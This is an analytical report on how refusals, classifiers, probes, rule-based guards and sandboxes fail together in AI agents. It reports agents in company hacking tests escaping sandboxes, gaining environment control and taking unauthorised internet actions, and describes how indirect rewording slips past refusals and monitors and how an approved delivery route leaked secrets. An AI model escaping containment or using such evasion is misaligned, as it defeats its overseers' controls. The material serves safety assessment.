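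METR, an outside evaluator, confirmed much of what OpenAI's agents did, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the safeguards worked. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. The most useful addition would be a live test in a sealed environment, in which an outside group switches each safeguard on and off while keeping the tasks and models the same.

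### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI's sandbox failed because agents found an unknown flaw, and Anthropic's failed because someone had left a connection open. Both failures were so damaging because each company had turned off learned safeguards, trusting the containment. OpenAI had described its environment as "highly isolated", and Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment.

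Suppose, using invented numbers, that containment fails in 1% of tests and the learned safeguards would miss 5% of the attacks that follow. If the failures are independent and both layers are on, harm occurs in 0.05% of tests. If the company turns off the learned safeguards whenever it believes containment will hold, harm occurs in 1% of tests, or 20 times as often. The same reasoning applies to any system where a company removes one layer because it trusts another.

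The companies also removed the safeguards in the setting that tested containment the most. Anthropic points out that hacking tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. Some of the tasks were impossible, which made the models more likely to look for a way out of the sandbox. Asking a coding agent to fix a bug tests the sandbox much less, and customers usually have the learned safeguards running as well.

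The companies had a sound reason to turn off refusals and classifiers, since a test that lets the model decline would underestimate what an attacker could do with it. But this justifies removing only the safeguards that interfere with the measurement. A second network barrier would not affect the result, nor would a monitor that ignores attacks on the permitted target but stops the run if the model reaches anything else. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, and it asks its testing partners to check the sandbox before every evaluation and confirm that each task is solvable.

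An assessor should therefore ask which learned safeguards are active wherever a company runs an agent, including test systems and research clusters. The public product's refusal rate is weak evidence of how a copy of the model with reduced refusals and a different system prompt will behave.

The instructions for these exercises had stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic now recommends that its partners instead tell the model that it should not access the internet. This instruction still prohibits access if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the old statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that everything it reaches is simulated.

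## Testing whether refusals and other learned safeguards fail together

A company that leaves its learned safeguards on usually runs more than one, typically the model's own refusals and a separate classifier. The more often both miss the same requests, the less the second one adds. Researchers have measured this overlap for several learned safeguards, and it is usually larger than chance would produce, partly because some requests are harder to catch than others.

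### The formula for two layers

When two layers check the same inputs, the share that gets past both is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate if they fail independently. The failure correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' results across inputs, with each miss scored 1 and each catch scored 0. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of those scores, and multiplying it by φ gives the extra joint miss rate compared with independent failure. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation.

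If each layer misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. That rate is 1% when φ is 0, 3.7% when φ is 0.3 and 10% when φ is 1.

φ can reach 1 only if the layers miss exactly the same inputs, so their miss rates have to be equal. Suppose one layer misses 10% and the other 1%. Even if every input that beats the better layer also beats the weaker one, the weaker layer still misses another 9% that the better one catches, so the columns can't match. With p₂ as the smaller rate, the highest possible φ is √(p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂))), which here is about 0.3. The same φ of 0.3 therefore means partial overlap when both layers miss 10%, but complete overlap in this pair, where the weaker layer adds nothing.

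For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, warn against comparing φ across pairs with different miss rates. They also note that the formula assumes both layers receive the same input. In a real stack, one layer may change the prompt or the model's instructions before the next one acts.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Long before language models, engineers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the teams would make different mistakes and a majority vote would correct them. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 programs, written by students at two universities, on a million inputs each. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

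A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown how this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

joint failure rate = p² + variance of θ

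where p is the average failure rate of one program. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so 26% of the time instead of 25%.

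The effect can be much larger for safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two layers each miss 82% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 2% of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent for any given attack, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02², or 6.8%, whereas multiplying the overall miss rates gives 1%. The φ for this pair is 0.64, although the only weakness the layers share is a higher miss rate on the same attacks.

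AI coding agents have the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by agents from several vendors in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake, and programs from different vendors often failed on exactly the same inputs.

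Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, though, and any two sound programs could outvote it. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini likewise conclude that separately written versions bring some gain in reliability but that experts disagree about how much.

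Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns programs drawn at random from one pool. Builders who deliberately use different methods can do better if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. An assessor therefore needs to know what makes a request hard for a model to refuse and whether that also makes it hard for a classifier to catch.

### How wording affects refusals

The wording of a request may cause refusals and other learned safeguards to fail together. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions that asked for the same thing but stated the aim bluntly, directly or indirectly. Karne gave each version to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, eight times and counted that version as answered if the model complied at least once.

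Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt form every time but answered a softer one.

Karne graded the answers against the original request to check whether the softer versions were just milder requests that the model was right to answer. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344. Two people also compared the three versions of 100 requests. One judged that they asked for the same thing in 97% of cases, and the other in 100%. They were less consistent in telling the blunt version from the direct one, so the contrast between the indirect version and the other two is better supported. Larsen's finding that models refuse more consistently when a request contains alarming words fits that contrast.

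A language model wrote almost all the indirect versions, so they may be more uniform than real users' requests. The jump from 12 to 340 shows how much wording can matter, but it isn't an estimate of how often Gemma gives harmful answers in actual use.

### What the monitors caught

Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were classifiers that read the text. Two were probes, which are small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, also reads activations. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, so they all had the same false-alarm rate.

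The monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request Gemma refused as one it answered. The table gives the results for the indirect versions. Its last three columns come from applying the formula to Karne's rounded figures, with the refusal as one layer and the monitor as the other.

| Monitor | Flagged, of refused requests | Flagged, of answered requests | φ with refusals | Past both, if independent | Past both, actual |
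|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 0.1 | 22% | 24% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 0.2 | 24% | 28% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 0.3 | 32% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 0.3 | 45% | 50% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 0.4 | 29% | 40% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 0.5 | 30% | 42% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 0.5 | 29% | 41% |

Llama Guard 3 has the largest gap between refused and answered requests but not the highest φ. It missed 85% of all indirect requests, while Gemma failed to refuse 53%. With rates that far apart, φ can't exceed about 0.44.

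The overlap was greatest for the monitors that read Gemma's activations, which makes sense because Gemma's decision to refuse depends on the same activations. The overlap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons about each request using a written policy. Its ratio on indirect requests was 1.1 (95% interval 1.0 to 1.3), so it may have almost no gap there, but its ratio on direct requests was 2.0. When Karne repeated the test of the four text classifiers with another open model, Qwen3-32B, the ratios on indirect requests ranged from 1.0 to 3.4.

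Gemma's refusals also added protection on top of a monitor for the indirect requests. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard would have let through 41% of them, and refusals cut that to 24%. For the attention probe, refusals cut the share from 55% to 41%, but would have cut it to 29% if the two safeguards had failed independently. Across the probes, refusals added only about half the protection expected from independent failures.

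All the requests were single questions in English, with no tools involved. Claude Code's classifier compares an agent's action with what the user asked for, and the wording of a request may affect it less.

### Why adding more monitors helped so little

Running two monitors and blocking anything that either one flags catches more, but it also raises more false alarms. Karne's best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer form, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but it flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. Loosening gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts would have cut its misses to 116, nearly as few as the pair's, without a second monitor.

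When Karne held each pair of monitors to a total false alarm rate of 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor. The best pair missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores, instead of blocking whatever either one flagged, worked better for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

Stacking failed mainly because each monitor missed at least 44% of these requests on its own, and because sharing the false-alarm budget made every monitor flag fewer requests. Karne's explanation, that the monitors miss the same kinds of requests, accounts for only part of the failure. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence predicts, but the excess was small. The pair that missed 163 would have missed 149 if its failures had been independent, only four fewer than the 153 that one monitor missed.

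The small excess fits Eckhardt and Lee's result that failures are closer to independent when difficulty varies less. All 344 requests had got past Gemma in a softer form, so they varied less in difficulty than the full set.

### Reading blunt wording as harm

Karne suggests the cause is that the model and the monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. As a request's wording softened but its intent stayed the same, an internal measure of its perceived harmfulness fell in both Gemma and Qwen3Guard, one of the text classifiers.

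To test whether wording alone could change a verdict, Karne left the text of each request unchanged and shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between those for blunt and indirect requests. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. A random shift of the same size left the share at 26%. A shift calculated only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised it to 96%, so Qwen3Guard seems to respond to bluntness even when it is unrelated to harm.

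This is good evidence about one classifier. Karne says it is consistent with a shared cause but doesn't prove one, because the experiment altered only Qwen3Guard, not Gemma.

If wording is the problem, training a classifier on requests in all three wordings should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197, including 105 that Gemma had answered when they were worded indirectly. The table gives the results after Karne reset each version to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

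| Training data | Caught, of the 105 answered | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with an alarming word flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings each | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When only the harmful requests in the training data appeared in three wordings, the classifier learned to treat indirect phrasing itself as suspicious. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of that error, but the classifier still tended to flag innocent questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Another version added harmless requests containing alarming words and a penalty for changing verdicts on harmless text. It halved those false alarms to 4.8% and still caught 88% of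 harmful requests.

Karne tried the usual remedy for false alarms, adding safe prompts to the classifier's training data. The prompts came from a benchmark of needless refusals, and adding them erased everything the classifier had gained on 24 other benchmarks. These prompts are mostly indirect and close to harmful topics, so the classifier learned to treat that style of writing as safe even when the request was harmful.

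The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates the benefit in practice, because the same kind of rewriting produced both the training and test requests. On the 24 other benchmarks, the average share caught rose from 44% to 55%, a smaller but still useful gain.

### Seven safeguards and one baseline

Karne's experiment had no attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied attackers who adapt, using seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a separate classifier, two probes, two filters that look for unusual text and a system prompt that encourages refusals. An attacker who adapts to each safeguard sends different inputs to each one, so Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that researchers often treat as one:

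- Can attackers get the same harmful behaviours past each safeguard, if they adapt to each one separately?
- Do the safeguards miss the same inputs?
- How often does an attacker beat the whole stack?

The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to the question about inputs, and answering one question doesn't settle the others. For example, two safeguards might both fail to prevent the same behaviour, but on different prompts, so that each would catch the prompts the other missed.

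For the question about behaviours, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful tasks. Excluding the classifier, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because when they repeatedly ran the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguards, results from pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Five of the 15 safeguard pairs exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates behind it.

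The correlation of 0.62 shows that the safeguards did not fail independently. Much of the correlation seems to come from differences in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Some harmful behaviours are easy to get out of Vicuna and others are hard, whichever safeguard is in place. Adjusting for how often each behaviour succeeded without safeguards cut the average correlation from 0.59 to 0.17.

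Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a different explanation, that safeguards around the same model fail together because they all depend on it. Their experiment could not confirm this or rule it out. The remaining correlation was too small to distinguish from the baseline and could also have come from the choice of tasks or from using one automated grader for every result. Testing the idea would require changing the underlying model while keeping the safeguards the same.

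Pairs that included the classifier had correlations (φ) of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values don't show that the classifier and the other safeguards complement each other. The classifier missed 3% of attacks and one of the text filters missed 72%, which limits φ for that pair to about 0.11, the value measured. Nearly every behaviour that got past the classifier also got past the filter, so the filter added almost nothing to the classifier's protection.

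For the question about inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. Two safeguards had a φ of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked any prompts. Each also had a φ of 1 when compared with using no safeguard. Without that comparison, the two safeguards would have looked as if they worked but missed the same attacks.

### Beating the whole stack

Attacks on six safeguards together, without the classifier, succeeded 57% of the time. The best of the six alone let through 65% of attacks, and the rate predicted for the combination from separate tests was 47%. Combining the six therefore lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18. With the classifier added, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 3% for the classifier alone.

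The classifier's miss rate was 3% against the first attack but 19% against a different kind of attack, even though the second attacker made about one thirtieth as many attempts. An assessor who had tested only the first attack would have underestimated the miss rate against the second by a factor of about six.

The stack was also nearly unusable, refusing 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while Vicuna alone refused 8. Adding up the refusals from the separate tests gave a prediction of 60, so those tests understated both the refusals of harmless prompts and the attack success rate.

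Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama-2-7b, which refuses more readily. The basic attack succeeded only about 15% of the time on that model, and the baseline varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, so it was too unstable to compare other results with. Correlation is hard to measure when safeguards rarely fail. This limits what the method can show about current commercial models, whose refusals and classifiers may fail only a few times in a test.

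### Scoring the second layer on what the model would answer

Given Karne's results, evaluators should score a second learned layer on the requests the model would have answered, because a classifier that blocks a request the model would have refused prevents no additional harm.

On Llama-2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 attack prompts. Most of those prompts would have failed anyway, so the harmful answers that got through were almost the same as with no safeguard (φ = 0.97).

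To apply the rule, an assessor first runs each harmful case several times with the second layer off and keeps the cases in which the model complied. The next step is to measure how many of those the second layer misses, with its threshold set on the company's ordinary traffic. The joint miss rate is then

joint miss rate = share the model answers × share of those that the second layer misses

This gives the right answer whatever φ is, so the assessor doesn't have to estimate the correlation separately. Karne's directly worded requests show how much the choice of cases matters. Gemma answered 11% of them, and Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of the full set. Multiplying those rates predicts a joint miss rate of 2.5%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 65% of the requests Gemma answered, so the actual joint rate was 7.1%, nearly three times as high.

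For an agent, the equivalent test is to score the classifier on harmful actions the agent has already chosen to attempt, as Anthropic did with its auto mode classifier. The 17% miss rate from that test is the second factor in the formula, but the test did not measure the first.

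## Testing whether learned and rule-based layers fail together

Two learned safeguards often miss the same requests, partly because both respond to wording and the same requests are hard for both. A coded rule doesn't interpret meaning, so it might miss different cases than a model does. Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* by giving the same agent actions to a set of coded rules and four LLM judges.

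### How Yang compared rules with judges

Yang collected 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands, each labelled allow, warn or block. The 560 labelled "block" are the harmful cases. Every layer received each action and returned allow, warn, block or review, where "review" means sending the action to a person. At first, Yang counted a harmful action as missed if the layer returned allow or warn.

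The rules were the default policy of AgentTrust, Yang's own tool for checking agents' actions. Each of the 174 rules searches the text for a pattern. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. In 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5, the service ran the older Opus 4.8 instead, so the "Opus" results mix two models. Yang checked the two models' results separately and found almost no correlation with the rules in either set.

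The judges didn't receive the human-written descriptions of the actions, because 126 of the 560 contained a word that revealed the answer. The rules' input did include the descriptions, but removing those descriptions changed only two verdicts on harmful actions.

### Two pairs with similar miss rates

| Pair | Miss rates | Joint miss rate, if independent | Joint miss rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
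| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 of 560) | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The Opus judge alone missed 59 harmful actions. Adding the Haiku judge cut that to 29, while adding the rules instead cut it to 7, even though the rules alone missed more than Haiku alone. The correlation formula from the previous section gives a φ of about 0.43 for Opus and Haiku, and a very slightly negative φ for Opus and the rules.

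Judges from different companies also tended to miss the same cases. Yang added a DeepSeek judge, and its misses correlated with those of the other judges about as strongly as the Claude models' misses did with one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar result for programs written by 12 models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

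### Multiplication-equivalent layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Yang's answer is a count of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If k independent layers each miss a share g, together they miss gᵏ. Given the joint miss rate, the formula finds k, the number of such layers that would produce it.

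For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119), or about 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because the rules and Opus both missed 7 actions, when 7.9 would be expected if their misses were independent. For Haiku and Opus, g is about 0.105 and n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105), or about 1.32, so the two judges together missed about as many actions as one and a third independent layers would.

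A pair can score above 1 even if one of its layers adds nothing. The joint miss rate can't be higher than the better layer's own miss rate, so n has a floor:

floor = ln(smaller miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 for two layers with equal miss rates, as with Haiku and Opus, and 1.06 for the rules and Opus. It rises quickly as the miss rates diverge. Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful actions and a set of rules misses 53%, including everything the judge misses. The rules then add no protection, but n is 1.65, which would look like most of a second layer to anyone who didn't know the floor.

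### Rules outside their domain

Yang's harmful actions came from three collections, and the rules did far worse on one of them. The Opus column below isn't in the paper but is calculated from the correlations and joint misses that Yang gives for each collection, so its figures could be off by one.

| Collection | Harmful actions | Missed by rules | Missed by Opus | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
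| AgentTrust's own benchmark, used to tune the rules | 129 | 8 (6.2%) | about 11 | 0 |
| Later collection from the same project | 344 | 21 (6.1%) | about 47 | 6 |
| Held-out collection on cloud systems, databases and software supply chains | 87 | 46 (52.9%) | about 1 | 1 |

The rules missed 52.9% of the held-out actions because a text rule catches only patterns that someone anticipated, and the default rules weren't written for cloud systems. The rates near 6% make the rules look better than they are, because when an action in the second collection exposed a gap, the project's developers added a rule for it and kept the action in the collection.

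The predicted and actual joint miss rates match closely partly because the collections were combined. The rules did badly on the cloud actions, where Opus missed almost nothing, and Opus made most of its mistakes elsewhere. The two shared 7 misses, but would have shared about 4 if they had failed independently within each collection. With so few cases, that excess could be chance (p = 0.17 in Yang's test). Still, a company whose agent does only one kind of work may find that its rules and its judge complement each other less well than they did in the combined data.

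Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on risky shell scripts from another research team. Of the 558 scripts that every judge assessed, the rules failed to stop 77% and the judges 60% to 73%. When the rules were paired with a judge, their misses fell a little under halfway between complete overlap and independence. These pairs still overlapped less than pairs of judges did, but neither kind of pair gave much protection, because every layer missed most of the scripts.

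### Why accuracy didn't predict added protection

The extra cloud rules from Yang's earlier study caught 17 more harmful actions in the held-out collection, cutting the rules' misses from 46 to 29, but all four judges had already caught those 17. Across the full data, the extra rules added nothing to any group of three judges.

A very inaccurate layer can still stop harmful actions that other layers miss. A simple blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but for each group of three judges, it stopped two or three that the group had missed. The full set of 174 rules stopped between 17 and 28 more, depending on the group, and a fourth judge stopped between 0 and 13.

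As with a second learned layer, a new layer's value depends on how many attacks it catches that the other layers miss. A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much refusals add to an egress filter. A model that refuses 95% of attempts to send data to unlisted addresses may add almost nothing, because the filter already blocks those addresses. But the filter allows traffic to permitted addresses, so a model that refuses only 20% of attempts to misuse one could be the only protection there.

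The number of multiplication-equivalent layers, n, can also mislead here. When Yang added the cloud rules, n for the rules and Opus on the held-out collection fell from 1.75 to 1.61, although their joint misses didn't change. If one layer improves by catching only what the other already catches, the formula counts that as extra overlap. The formula is useful for choosing which kinds of layer to combine, but the joint miss rate is a better measure of how much harm gets through.

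### Counting "send to a human" as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. A "review" answer catches a harmful action only if the reviewer then blocks it, and Yang's test had no human reviewers. He therefore scored everything twice, counting "review" first as a catch and then as a miss.

| Result | If "review" is a catch | If "review" is a miss |
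|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, by far the lowest | 9.8%, close to Opus |
| Correlation between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions that GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

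Yang counts these as five reversed conclusions, though several are changes of degree. In every case, counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. The difference between rules and judges appeared with both methods. With "review" counted as a miss, any two of the four judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09.

A better method is to estimate how often the reviewer would stop the action. In Anthropic's controlled test, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a reviewer would stop about 6 of GPT-5.5's 47 escalations, and the judge and reviewer together would miss 49 of the 560 actions, or almost 9%. This estimate could be too pessimistic, because someone who handles only occasional escalations may be more careful than someone who approves commands all day. The same problem arises if an agent's request for confirmation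 is counted as a refusal, because the user still has to decide whether to stop the action.

### How firm the result is

Seven joint misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate of the rules and Opus is 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be almost twice the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang planned a formal test of whether the layers fail independently, but it didn't establish that they do. The test used an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one the rules caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang required the 90% interval to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed. For the rules and Opus, the ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.79. Three of the pairs had too little data to pass even with a ratio of exactly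 1, so the failure isn't evidence that the layers depend on each other. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses clearly overlap, so Yang rejected that test as a way of showing independence.

No attacker adapted to the layers either. Someone who knew the rules could write a harmful action that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it. Disguising an action might make a judge more suspicious, since two judges both missed encoded or indirect commands less often than plain ones. But each pair of judges in Yang jointly missed at most three encoded or indirect commands, and nobody had written such commands to defeat these particular judges.

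A larger problem for judging refusals is that Yang tested neither refusals nor containment. He assumed that the agent was already compromised and would attempt every action. His judges saw only the proposed action, whereas a model that refuses has also read the user's request and any planted instructions. His coded rules, like the judges, read the text of a command, but a sandbox acts when the command tries to open a file or a connection, however it is written. A sandbox and a refusal might therefore overlap less than Yang's rules and judges did, but we can't tell from his data.

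### Looking for a test of refusals against real containment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the same attacks against both a model's refusals and a real sandbox or egress filter and recorded both results for each attack. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers fail independently enough for defence in depth to work. Researchers also tend to study refusals and execution controls separately. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes resistance to injection and controls on execution as "independent axes", but it uses the phrase to organise the field and does not measure whether the two fail independently.

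Several studies come close to testing whether the two layers fail together. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) attacked three agents running on five commercial models and recorded which layer decided the outcome of each of 900 attempts. In each attempt, another agent tried to get the target to install a program that would steal decoy files. The rule-based layer consisted of rules in the agent software, such as limits on where the agent could write and which commands it could run.

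| | Rules stopped it | Rules let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Model refused or stopped partway (575) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model complied fully (325) | 82 | 243 |

The 243 attacks that got past both layers give a joint miss rate of 27% for this test. But Han's results can't show how much the refusals added, because the 575 attacks that the model refused never reached the rules. Refusals prevented no thefts if the rules would have stopped all of these attacks, about 430 if the rules would have stopped the same quarter as in the second row, and 575 if the rules would have stopped none. Han also tuned the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so the shares don't predict what a real attacker would achieve.

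*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) has the same gap. Of 100 tasks, coded rules blocked 38 and the model refused 54, and the paper concludes that the two are "additive, not redundant". But the counts don't show whether the rules would also have blocked the 54 tasks the model refused. If the rules would have blocked all of them, the refusals were redundant.

Other researchers have tested agents with and without containment, but haven't varied refusals in the same way. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tried 88 dangerous commands with and without an operating-system sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 that otherwise ran, and no command ran only when the sandbox was on. In a set of 94 commands, the agent refused 5. Jing doesn't report whether the sandbox would have stopped those 5.

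In *Silent Egress* (2026), with 30 runs per setting, a stricter system prompt cut the share of runs that leaked data from 100% to 66.7%, and a list of permitted domains blocked every leak. The results favour the list, but they can't show whether the two layers fail together, because the list never failed. A useful test would have to include the ways containment fails in practice, such as a permitted address that accepts uploads to anyone's account.

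Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, did include a permitted network route. They gave a coding agent tasks under several combinations of a sandbox and a guard that checked each proposed action against coded rules. The sandbox blocked all network access, so one combination added a program outside it that delivered any request the guard approved.

| Setting | Attacks that caused harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
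|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox, with outside delivery | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

Adding the guard and the delivery program to the sandbox raised the number of harmful runs from 0 to 4. The guard checked where a request was going but not what it contained, so the delivery program sent secrets to an approved address. Separate miss rates could not have predicted this, because the sandbox had no opportunity to block those requests. Claude Code's auto mode carries a similar risk, since one wrong approval by its classifier also opens the egress filter.

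The sandbox had a perfect score, but it also made every task that needed the network fail, which is why a company might want the delivery program. The experiment was small, with one model and two runs of each task, and it did not test the agent's own refusals separately. Even without the guard or the sandbox, 24 of the 36 attacks did no harm, but the model may have refused, failed or ignored the planted text.

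Model refusals can be mistaken for containment. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined published test runs in which no attack succeeded against four security policies, one of which denied network access. The sandbox was turned off in every run, and the paper found no sign that any software had blocked an action. The transcript mentioned a policy in 86 of the 520 runs. The results are consistent with a model that was told about the restrictions and followed them without enforcement. Anyone who credited the network policy with those results would have been relying on refusals without knowing it.

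To fill in the unknown row of Han's table, a researcher could run each attack with containment open, in a sealed test network, and record whether the model refuses. Whether or not it did, the researcher would then send a prepared version of the harmful action directly to the sandbox and egress filter. That would give both results for every attack, and the protection that refusals add would be the containment's own miss rate minus the joint miss rate.

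### Failures that affect both layers

Even that experiment would measure overlap only while both layers were running as intended, so it would not detect a common-cause failure, in which one event or decision disables several layers at once. Suppose two layers have a joint miss rate of 1.3%, as Yang's rules and Opus did, but one mistake turns both off for 1% of the year. If attacks are spread evenly, the joint miss rate for the year is about 2.2%. If the mistake lasts for 5% of the year, the rate is about 6.2%, and most of the harm comes from a failure the experiment didn't test.

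One possible reason the layers fail together is that the same team often chooses the model, writes its system prompt and sets the permission rules. AI companies created this risk in their own tests when they removed refusals or classifiers because they trusted the containment. In a separate UK AI Security Institute test, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and run it without cyber safeguards, so two layers were missing, but neither had failed.

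Layers can also depend on the same supporting system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "foundational control" for things like identity checks and logs, which other controls depend on. Han's results include an example that affects refusals. Hermes, one of the three agents, labels incoming messages with a warning that the sender is untrusted. Models refused 69% of attacks in Hermes, compared with 35% and 46% in the other two agents, and further tests confirmed that such labels help a model recognise an attack. If an update broke the deterministic code that adds the label, the model would probably refuse less often.

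A shared configuration error can do more damage than either layer's ordinary failures. The connection left open in Anthropic's hacking exercises broke the containment and made Claude's instructions misleading. A test with a correctly configured network would have shown no link between the two layers' failures.

The dependence between the two layers' failures is hardest to measure when a capable agent attacks both layers. The harmful actions in Yang's study were fixed pieces of text, and Jing assumed that the agent couldn't alter the permission checks or their log. OpenAI's agents had more freedom, and according to *AI Safety* (2026), what they learned about gaining control over their environment carried over from one test run to the next.

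An agent like this makes the sandbox more likely to fail when its refusals do. A model that attacks may spend hours looking for a way out of its sandbox, which a model that refuses has no reason to do. The sandbox's failure rate across ordinary sessions therefore underestimates its failure rate in sessions where refusals have failed, which are the only sessions where an assessor needs the sandbox to make up for them.

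## Deciding how much credit to give refusals

Nobody has measured how often refusals and containment fail together, but an assessor still has to decide how much credit to give refusals. Credit is the reduction in risk that an assessor attributes to a layer. Chemical engineers make the same kind of decision about control systems, operators and relief valves, and they have rules for when to give a safeguard credit and how much.

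### How chemical plants credit a safeguard

Engineers use a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which considers one cause and one consequence at a time. They estimate how often the cause occurs, then multiply by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the layer fails when the plant needs it:

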